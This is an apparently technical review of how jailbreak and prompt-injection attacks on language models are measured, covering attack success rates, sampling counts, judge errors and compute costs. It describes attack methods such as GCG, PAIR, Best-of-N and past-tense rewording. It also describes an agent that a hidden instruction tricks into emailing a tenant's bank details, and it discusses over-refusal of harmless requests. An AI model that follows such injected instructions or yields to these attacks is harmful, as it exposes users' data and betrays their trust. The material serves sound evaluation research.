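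That makes the conclusion seem slightly too strong. Nguyen and colleagues found a 93-point gap between two ways of scoring the same attack, which ranked first of eight by one method and last by the other. Many published comparisons rest on much smaller differences.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to define than attacks on classifiers, because some outputs should never appear whatever the input. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent questions, so that no single answer is a failure by itself. A rule about outputs can also count too many of them as failures. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output is harmful but gives the user nothing new.

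The argument is weakest for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues list defining success as a difficulty there too, but they also say the attacker's goal is often clear. If a hidden instruction tells an AI system to send an email, an evaluator can check whether the system sent it.

### The case for simpler goals

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently identified a similar problem but were more hopeful about solving it. They argue that current tests confuse what a model ought to do with how hard it is to make the model do something else. HarmBench, for instance, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than vulnerability to attack.

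They also assume that automated attacks on language models are weak mainly because the search algorithms are weak. If so, researchers can improve the algorithms on tasks where success is obvious, without first agreeing on what is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues suggest several:

- Test whether an attack can make the model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.
- Measure how far the attack raises the probability of a chosen reply, so that no judge has to read any output.
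- Train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input, and see whether the attack can extract the key.

The secret key is the best of these ideas. The testers know that a successful input exists because they put it there, so an attack that fails to find it is weak. With an ordinary chatbot, a failed attack might mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker didn't look hard enough.

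Measuring the probability of a chosen reply is riskier. Attacks such as GCG usually target an opening like "Sure, here is", so the measure can again count empty agreement as a failure. Beyer and colleagues note that a model can write the whole opening and still end with a safe reply. Conversely, a model trained to resist fixed openings can still fail under other attacks, as R2D2 did on rewritten requests.

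Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on simplified tasks may not carry over to real attacks, and their own examples raise doubts about the proposal. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to get past most leading models at the time, and people rather than search algorithms discovered these tricks.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for research aimed at scientific understanding. They accept vaguer goals for work that exposes a serious, immediate danger, where one convincing example may be enough.

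### Forbidding mathematics

Another approach is to make models refuse harmless questions that have right answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Jailbreak Tax* with questions about mathematics or biology, then attacked the models and checked whether their answers were correct. This restores the labelled test set and lets evaluators identify answers that are confident but false.

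The experiments used three methods to make models refuse. Some models were instructed not to answer, and others were trained to refuse. The third method, used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded sums to mention things like bombs. A parallel set of sums about unicorns and magic potions was used to check that the odd wording alone didn't confuse the model.

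The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training or attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without refusal training or attack

Accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model answers, so the tax doesn't depend on how often the attack gets past the refusal. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. When it was instructed to refuse them, only about 8% of the answers extracted by PAIR, the rewriting attack, were correct, a tax of about 91%.

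Other attacks reduced accuracy much less. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and their answers lowered it only slightly, as did retraining the model to answer again. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the attacks Nikolić and colleagues tried cut accuracy by at most 26%. They found no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy, so a success rate based on refusals can't be used to judge the quality of the replies.

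Part of PAIR's jailbreak tax, the drop in accuracy it causes, may come from rewriting the problem, which can remove a number or a condition. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also tested a version instructed to leave the question unchanged. The cause makes little difference to an attacker, who can't use a good answer to the wrong question.

Souly and colleagues had found a similar loss by applying 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither test gave grounds for refusal, so any fall in quality came from the attack. The attacks that were best at getting safety-trained models to reply tended to lower quality the most. Nikolić and colleagues didn't find this pattern across their eight attacks, so it may depend on which attacks a study includes.

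These experiments measure whether an attack leaves the model's abilities intact, which is only part of what determines how much harm it could do. A model that can still do school mathematics after an attack may be unable to give useful instructions for forging signatures. It is also risky to infer safety from a high average tax, because some attacks barely reduce the model's abilities. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

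### Checking what an agent did

When an AI system acts as an agent, using tools such as email, calendars and payment services, testers can look at what it did instead of judging what it wrote.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to prompt injection. An agent works on a user's task in a simulated environment where some of the material it reads contains hidden instructions. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to summarise the lease and file the summary, and the landlord has hidden an instruction to forward the tenant's bank details by email. Afterwards, a program can check whether the summary is in the right folder, to see if the agent was still useful, and whether the email was sent, to see if the attack succeeded.

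Rando and colleagues describe such tests as more rigorous than asking a language model to judge a pretend scenario. But adding new tasks takes a lot of work, and the environments are still simulations.

This check measures harm more directly than a mathematics score does, since sending the bank details would itself be the harm. But the program detects only what its developers thought to check. If the hidden instruction tells the agent to describe the terms as fair, the agent will pass the check by saving a misleading summary in the right folder and sending no email. Somebody would have to read the summary to catch this, and they would again need a definition of failure.

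AgentHarm, a 2024 test, gives agents harmful tasks and can verify many of the results. According to Nikolić and colleagues, it still uses a language model to judge questions such as whether a phishing email is convincing. AgentHarm found that a jailbroken agent lost little of its ability, but it tested only one jailbreak.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request, is the opposite failure to a jailbreak. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, even though its attack success rate is zero under any sensible definition.

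Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, a small collection by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. For the tenant's chatbot, a tester might ask what makes a signature on a lease legally valid. CoCoNot, by Faeze Brahman and colleagues, includes 1,306 similar requests.

The requests must be clearly harmless, or the test will count reasonable refusals as failures. Beyer and colleagues criticise a larger collection for including a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want the model to refuse this request, and attackers use the same sort of excuse.

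Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks and 100 harmless lookalikes on two chatbots:

| | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 100 |
| Chatbot B | 4 | 3 |

A ranks first on attack success rate alone, although nobody would use it. Beyer and colleagues say that studies of defences should always report both figures, and that few do. Many report scores on general ability tests instead, but a chatbot can answer every question about algebra and still refuse to discuss signatures. There is little excuse for leaving out the refusal test, because it needs only one reply per request and no search for an attack.

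Over-refusal needs a definition too. A chatbot might respond to the question about valid signatures with three paragraphs of warnings and one vague sentence of advice. The tenant probably wouldn't consider that an answer, but a search for refusal phrases may count it as one.

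## What an attack success rate measures

Two careful teams could report very different attack success rates for the same chatbot, even if they agree on what counts as a failure and their judge never makes a mistake, because the rate also depends on how they count.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors study the patients in a trial to learn about future patients. Similarly, a tester who tries 100 forbidden requests wants to know how likely an attack is to achieve other goals of the same kind. Four choices determine that probability:

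- the success criterion
- the population of goals that the test requests represent
- the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows and may do
- the rule for combining attempts, such as whether one success in 50 tries is enough

Studies that differ in any of these estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, but that similar comparisons are common in jailbreak research.

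The term "attack success rate" (ASR) adds to the confusion because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and achieves 60 of the goals, once each. The ASR is 60%, although only 60 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

The rule for combining attempts matters even with two prompt templates. Suppose each template works on 40 of 100 requests, and both work on ten of the same requests. Either template alone has an ASR of 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers using the name "Top-1" both for the best single template's ASR and for the combined figure. If the attacker chose the template because it did best on these 100 requests, 40% is probably an overestimate of its ASR on new requests.

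The choice of goals also makes it harder to compare categories of harm. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may only mean that the chosen adult content requests were easier to get a model to answer.

### One try or many

The one-shot rate is the probability that a single sampled reply is a failure. The any-of-K rate is the probability that at least one of K sampled replies is. If each reply to a request fails with probability p, independently of the others, all K replies are safe with probability (1 − p)^K. The any-of-K rate for that request is therefore

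1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose the tenant's chatbot gives usable help with forgery once in every 100 replies. A tenant who asks once has a 1% chance of getting it. The chance rises to about 50% after 69 tries and 98% after 392.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, such as the temperature. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which appends an optimised string to the request, and concluded that their method was more effective.

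For GCG, they spent 500 steps improving the string for each request and then sampled one reply. For their own attack, they sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and had a scoring model pick the one most likely to count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own experiments that using such a scoring model, instead of checking every reply with the judge, lowered the ASR only modestly. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single reply succeeds.

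Because of this, we can't tell from the two figures whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, by testing 392 of the 500 strings it produces as it runs.

They also reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, sampling 49 replies to each at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore came from having many tries.

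Two invented models show how the any-of-K rate can change while the one-shot rate stays the same. Each faces 100 forbidden requests:

| | Chance of failure per reply | One-shot | Any-of-10 | Any-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% on every request | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Model B | 100% on ten requests, 0% on the other 90 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything out of model A, but nothing more out of model B after the first try. The one-shot rate doesn't show this difference, because it is the same for both models. Putting the average one-shot rate into the formula therefore doesn't reliably give the any-of-K rate. The result is right for model A but too high for any model whose weaknesses are less evenly spread.

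Raising the temperature seems to move a model from B's pattern towards A's. In the rerun, many requests became less likely to succeed, but many that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally. The average success rate barely changed, but the any-of-49 rate rose.

Repeating an unaltered request is a surprisingly strong attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak but only one attempt at each unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at temperature 2.0, and got an attack success rate of 83%. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

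The 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable because the two teams used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly forbidden. Temperature 2.0 is far above ordinary settings, and an attacker can use it only where the developer lets users control the temperature. Still, a study that tries a new jailbreak 50 times should also try the plain request 50 times.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One randomly alters letters and capitalization in the request, and the other, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one try per request, but by 15 tries the random alterations had the higher rate.

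The choice between the one-shot rate and the any-of-K rate depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The one-shot rate suits a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will see a bad reply. To estimate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying without the developer noticing, the any-of-K rate is more suitable. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider may find it easy to spot hundreds of nearly identical prompts, so an attacker may prefer to put more effort into one good prompt.

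### Testing only the most likely reply

Many jailbreak studies test only one reply per prompt, at temperature 0, which makes the results easy to repeat. But if the tenant's chatbot refuses to help with forgery 95 times in 100, its temperature-0 reply will most likely be a refusal, and the test will record a pass. Beyer and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, that a prompt tuned to work at temperature 0 may be unreliable once the model samples its replies.

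Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such a test can miss. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained open models. They compared the temperature-0 reply with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

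| Model | Most likely reply only | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look identical in the first column. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. With that many samples, even rare false positives from the judge would inflate the second column, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

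Few attackers would send the same request 10,000 times. But a popular chatbot receives far more requests than that each day, so its users as a group will see replies that occur about once in 10,000 requests.

### How many requests are enough

Even when two studies count successes the same way, chance affects their results. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 58%. If testers repeatedly drew 150 new requests from the same population and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

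Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests, 600 instead of 150. Common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500, and researchers often use a subset of 40, 50 or 100 to save money. With 150 requests per model, a difference between attack success rates of 50% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

Sampling 1,000 replies to each of the 150 requests would make the estimates for those requests very precise, but the 150 may still be an unrepresentative selection.

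Beyer and colleagues applied a significance test to a published claim by Guan and colleagues that OpenAI's o1 was better than earlier leading models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts by measuring the bars or points on a published chart:

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled correctly (StrongREJECT) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
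| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. On XSTest, o1 led by 4 points, and the standard error of the difference was about 2.6 points. The lead was about 1.55 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. The public data support the claim about harmful requests but not the claim about harmless ones.

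This test treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, although both models received the same requests. A test that compared the models request by request would probably be more sensitive, so the 0.12 may be slightly too high. Beyer and colleagues accept Guan and colleagues' overall conclusion because larger, private datasets also supported it, but researchers outside the big companies usually have only the public datasets.

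### Settings that nobody meant to test

An attack's success rate can also depend on technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 HarmBench requests, changing one detail at a time. They ran 250 steps per request and judged a reply at every step, so these are any-of-K rates:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
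| Looser filter for strings a user couldn't actually type | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Model parameters stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A system message contains the operator's standing instructions. A researcher might reasonably choose any of the six versions without mentioning the choice.

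Among the five versions with a system message, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. With 100 requests, each figure has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so chance may explain part of that range, but it can't plausibly explain the fall to 47% without a system message. If one team had tested a new defence without a system message and compared the result with another team's 77% for the undefended model, the defence would have appeared to work even if it did nothing.

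Small mistakes in an attack can change its success rate by a similar amount. Llama 2 begins every reply with an invisible space token. A version of GCG that leaves this token out of its target reply is trying to produce text the model would hardly ever write. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B was 63%, compared with 91% for the corrected version. The faulty attack raises no error message, so a researcher could easily mistake the lower figure for robustness.

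### Counting the attacker's costs

Giving every attack the same number of tries is fairer than comparing an attack that gets 392 tries with one that gets a single try, but some attacks use more compute per try than others. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its usual settings takes 256,000 forward passes for each request, while PAIR, the rewriting attack, takes about 60,000, not counting the judge. They recommend comparing attacks either at the same compute budget or at the same success rate.

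*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack takes in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The idea comes from cryptography, where experts rate a system by the work needed to break it. A forward pass takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs, where N is the number of model parameters and L is the number of tokens the model processes.

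For a budget of λ queries per request, they calculate two quantities:

- the risk, R(λ), which is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds within λ queries
- the average computation, C(λ), which is the number of FLOPs used per trial by that point, with each trial stopping as soon as it succeeds

A risk-compute curve plots risk, R, against average computation, C, as λ increases. Suppose each query takes 10 trillion FLOPs, and an attack succeeds on the first query in 40 of 100 trials. After one query, the risk is 40% and the average computation is 10 trillion FLOPs. Only the other 60 trials need a second query, so the average computation rises by 6 trillion, to 16 trillion. If 20 of those 60 succeed, the risk rises to 60%.

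The main summary figure is the average computation at the first budget where risk reaches 50%, which is 16 trillion FLOPs in this example. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report an "average efficiency", which they describe as the risk gained per FLOP. As printed, their formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation, which gives an average risk instead, so these values are harder to interpret.

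They tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which randomly applies one of eight ready-made disguises to the request. They used 200 HarmBench requests, repeated every test with ten random seeds, and allowed up to ten queries. A second benchmark of 100 requests ranked the models in much the same order. On the version of Tulu 3 8B with no safety training, the three attacks would look equally good in a table of success rates because all of them reached 100%, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50%.

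The most interesting comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is in trillions of FLOPs:

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, safety-trained | Computation, original | Computation, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Never reached 50% | 189 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

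The safety training made PAIR less successful and GCG much more successful. The published margins of error, one or two points, seem to reflect repeated runs on the same 200 requests. For a new set of requests, the margin would be up to about seven points. The changes for GCG and PAIR are far larger than seven points, but the change for JailBroken could be due to chance.

For PAIR, the two curves cross. The original model was harder to break with very little computation, but the safety-trained model was harder to break with more. A single ASR at ten queries would show only the second result.

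Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks written in natural language, which prepared the model for PAIR's rewritten requests but not for GCG's strings of odd tokens. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They also ran GCG for only ten steps, whereas researchers usually run it for hundreds. After ten steps the string may still be far from optimal, so part of the rise from 36% to 67% may come from trying a request ten times with gibberish attached. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every reply, so the comparison also depends on it judging both versions of Qwen equally well.

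Results that measure an attack by its total computation need care, because that total also depends on the size of the model. Among Qwen2.5 models, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each pass takes about 15 times as much computation, which accounts for most of the increase. The attack success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG.

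For JailBroken, the computation rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives little protection against low-compute attacks, and the ASR supports this conclusion, since it fell only from 99% to 94%. The 2.8-fold figure adds little support because the total includes the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per reply, while the target writes only a few hundred. By the paper's formula, the judge accounts for most of the computation in each try, whichever Qwen2.5 model is under attack.

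FLOPs are also only a rough guide to the burden on an attacker. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays by the token, may have to wait between queries, and risks losing the account. Someone who copies a working prompt from a website spends almost no money or effort.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a chatbot receives a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. Testers can't find such failures by ordinary sampling. Even if 100 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.6% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

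Feng and colleagues offer a fairly simple method, called SABER, for predicting the any-of-N rate for a large N from a smaller number of tries, n:

1. Try the attack n times on each request and count the successes.
2. Assume that the success probabilities of the different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Find the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero.
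3. Predict the any-of-N rate with the formula

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

The formula follows from the any-of-K rate. If each try at a request succeeds with probability θ, all N tries fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. If θ follows a Beta distribution across requests, the share of requests for which all N tries fail is approximately c × N^(−α) when N is large, where c doesn't depend on N. Dividing this by the same expression for n tries cancels c and leaves (n / N)^α.

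Suppose an attack on the tenant's chatbot succeeds on 70% of requests within 100 tries each, and the fitted α is 0.3. Allowing 1,000 tries should multiply the share of requests that still fail by (100 / 1,000)^0.3, or about 0.5. That share would fall from 30% to about 15%, bringing the ASR to about 85%.

An alternative is to estimate each request's success rate separately and put it into the any-of-K formula. A request with no successes in 100 tries then gets an estimated rate of zero, as if it could never succeed. In this example, the prediction for 1,000 tries would stay at 70%.

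Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 tries per request and compared the predictions with the measured rates. SABER was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points and the simpler method by 12. When random alterations were used against GPT-4.1 mini, the measured rate under one of the judges was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

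The assumption about the Beta distribution doesn't always hold. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack, which succeeded almost every time on some requests, rarely on others, and never in 100 tries on a large share of them. A single Beta distribution couldn't fit this pattern. The paper added a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero, but the model still didn't fit.

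SABER's formula can't represent a request that the model will never answer, so its predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of tries, N, grows. Its predictions for millions of tries deserve little trust. It also assumes that every try is independent, which is untrue of attacks such as PAIR that use earlier replies to choose the next prompt.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate for one request at a time. They make a deliberately less safe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, sample replies from that version, and correct for the change. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

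weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of these replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the original model instead would give only about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

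In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. The estimates also depend on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues used another language model to rephrase the requests, with no attempt to make them adversarial, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings.

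A developer therefore also needs to know how bad the worst of users' many requests will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a much smaller test. They calculate the probability of a harmful output for each test request, take the ten highest, and transform them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the worst of a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

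The forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same population as the test requests. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who studies the model's replies and changes tactics will soon send requests from outside it. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed harmful text, rather than of harmful replies in general, to save computation.

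For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds, and one in ten cases that reach each threshold passes it, the event's probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu tried this on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some competing methods estimated exactly zero when their search found nothing, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. The method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be by a developer worried about a catastrophic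 failure.

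## How wrong judges distort the results

Judges miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. The calculations so far have left out these errors, which don't average out when testers add more requests.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Two figures describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model gives one reply to each request and really fails on a share a of them. The judge correctly flags TPR × a of all the replies and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a), so on average

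expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems really fail on 50% of requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. But the expected ASR is 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply the following results for 1,000 replies from each system, of which 500 are real failures:

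| | TPR | FPR | Real failures flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 380 | 80 | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 450 | 150 | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system. On system A, 120 of them are missed failures, so the reported ASR is too low, while on system B, 150 are false alarms, so it is too high. A reader therefore can't tell from the judge's 80% accuracy which way the reported ASR is wrong.

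Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates the true rate when that rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it when the rate is above that threshold. For the judge's error rates on system B, the threshold is 75%.

False alarms matter most for robust models, because nearly all of their replies are acceptable and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. With system B's error rates, a defence that cut the true rate from 10% to 2% would lower the reported rate only from 36% to 31%.

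### Recovering the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50% for system A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50% for system B.

Testers have to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a sample of replies that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample, and they calculate that about 200 labelled examples can make it narrower than ten points. But in their example the judge flags 30% of replies and has an FPR of 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, their formula requires about 640 labels to make the interval that narrow.

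The correction becomes unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the judge then flags real failures hardly more often than it flags acceptable replies. If the two rates are 55% and 45%, the formula divides by 0.1, so a two-point error in the reported ASR becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists a TPR above the FPR as an assumption of the method.

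The formula is also useless if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, describes one such batch. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the corrected estimate was zero or below.

A judge's error rates on one model may not apply to another. If a tester used the judge's error rates on system A to correct the result for system B, the corrected rate for B would be (60 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 73%. The correction would widen the gap between the systems from 14 points to 23, although the true gap is zero.

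In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data when comparing two models on exam questions with known answers, using other language models as judges. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before deciding whether to share its error rates.

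### Small errors over many tries

The formula applies to one reply per request. When an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of K replies, the judge has K chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless replies to every request and the judge's FPR is 1%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.99^100, so the test would report an ASR of about 63% even though every reply was harmless.

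| FPR per reply | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a judge that misclassifies one reply will probably misclassify similar ones. This makes the totals lower than those in the table, but Beyer and colleagues point out that attacks with more tries still benefit more from false alarms.

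To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 tries, a judge needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%. To show that the rate is that low, people would have to identify about 6,000 acceptable replies, and the judge would have to flag none of them. Having people read only the replies that the judge flagged takes much less work. Beyer and colleagues recommend this wherever possible, especially for attacks with many tries.

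### How accurate judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. One was HarmBench's own classifier, trained to judge such replies. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao gave a short prompt. People had labelled about 270 of the replies (45%) as real failures.

Gao published each judge's TPR and its precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are real failures. The other columns follow from those figures:

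| Judge | TPR | Precision | FPR | Reported ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore give an ASR from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the prompts, so their wording may partly explain why the three general-purpose models performed poorly. Larger models might also do better.

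Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. The result equals TPR × a, so the correction removes false alarms but does not account for failures the judge missed. The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few failures, but makes almost no difference for the two Qwen models, as Gao acknowledges.

A judge's precision also depends on how common real failures are, so testers can't assume that the precision measured on one test applies to another. A judge with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 16% has a precision of about 83% when 45% of the replies are real failures, but only about 11% when 2% are.

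### A Coin Flip for Safety

The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) are much worse, as the title suggests. The researchers took 100 requests at random from HarmBench and tried five methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The methods were:

- plain requests, with repeated sampling
- GCG, which appends an optimised string
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
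- PAIR, the rewriting attack
- Best-of-N, which randomly alters characters in the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times

The researchers ran all the replies through a version of the StrongREJECT judge and kept only those that scored above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves, and a labelling company rated the other 4,272. In a check of 90 of the company's assignments, the two sets of ratings agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

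By these ratings, only 1,437 replies (22% of the total) were harmful, so most of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but it also reports that higher ratings were less common, which fits the counts and not the percentages. It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, although the two batches add up to 6,642.

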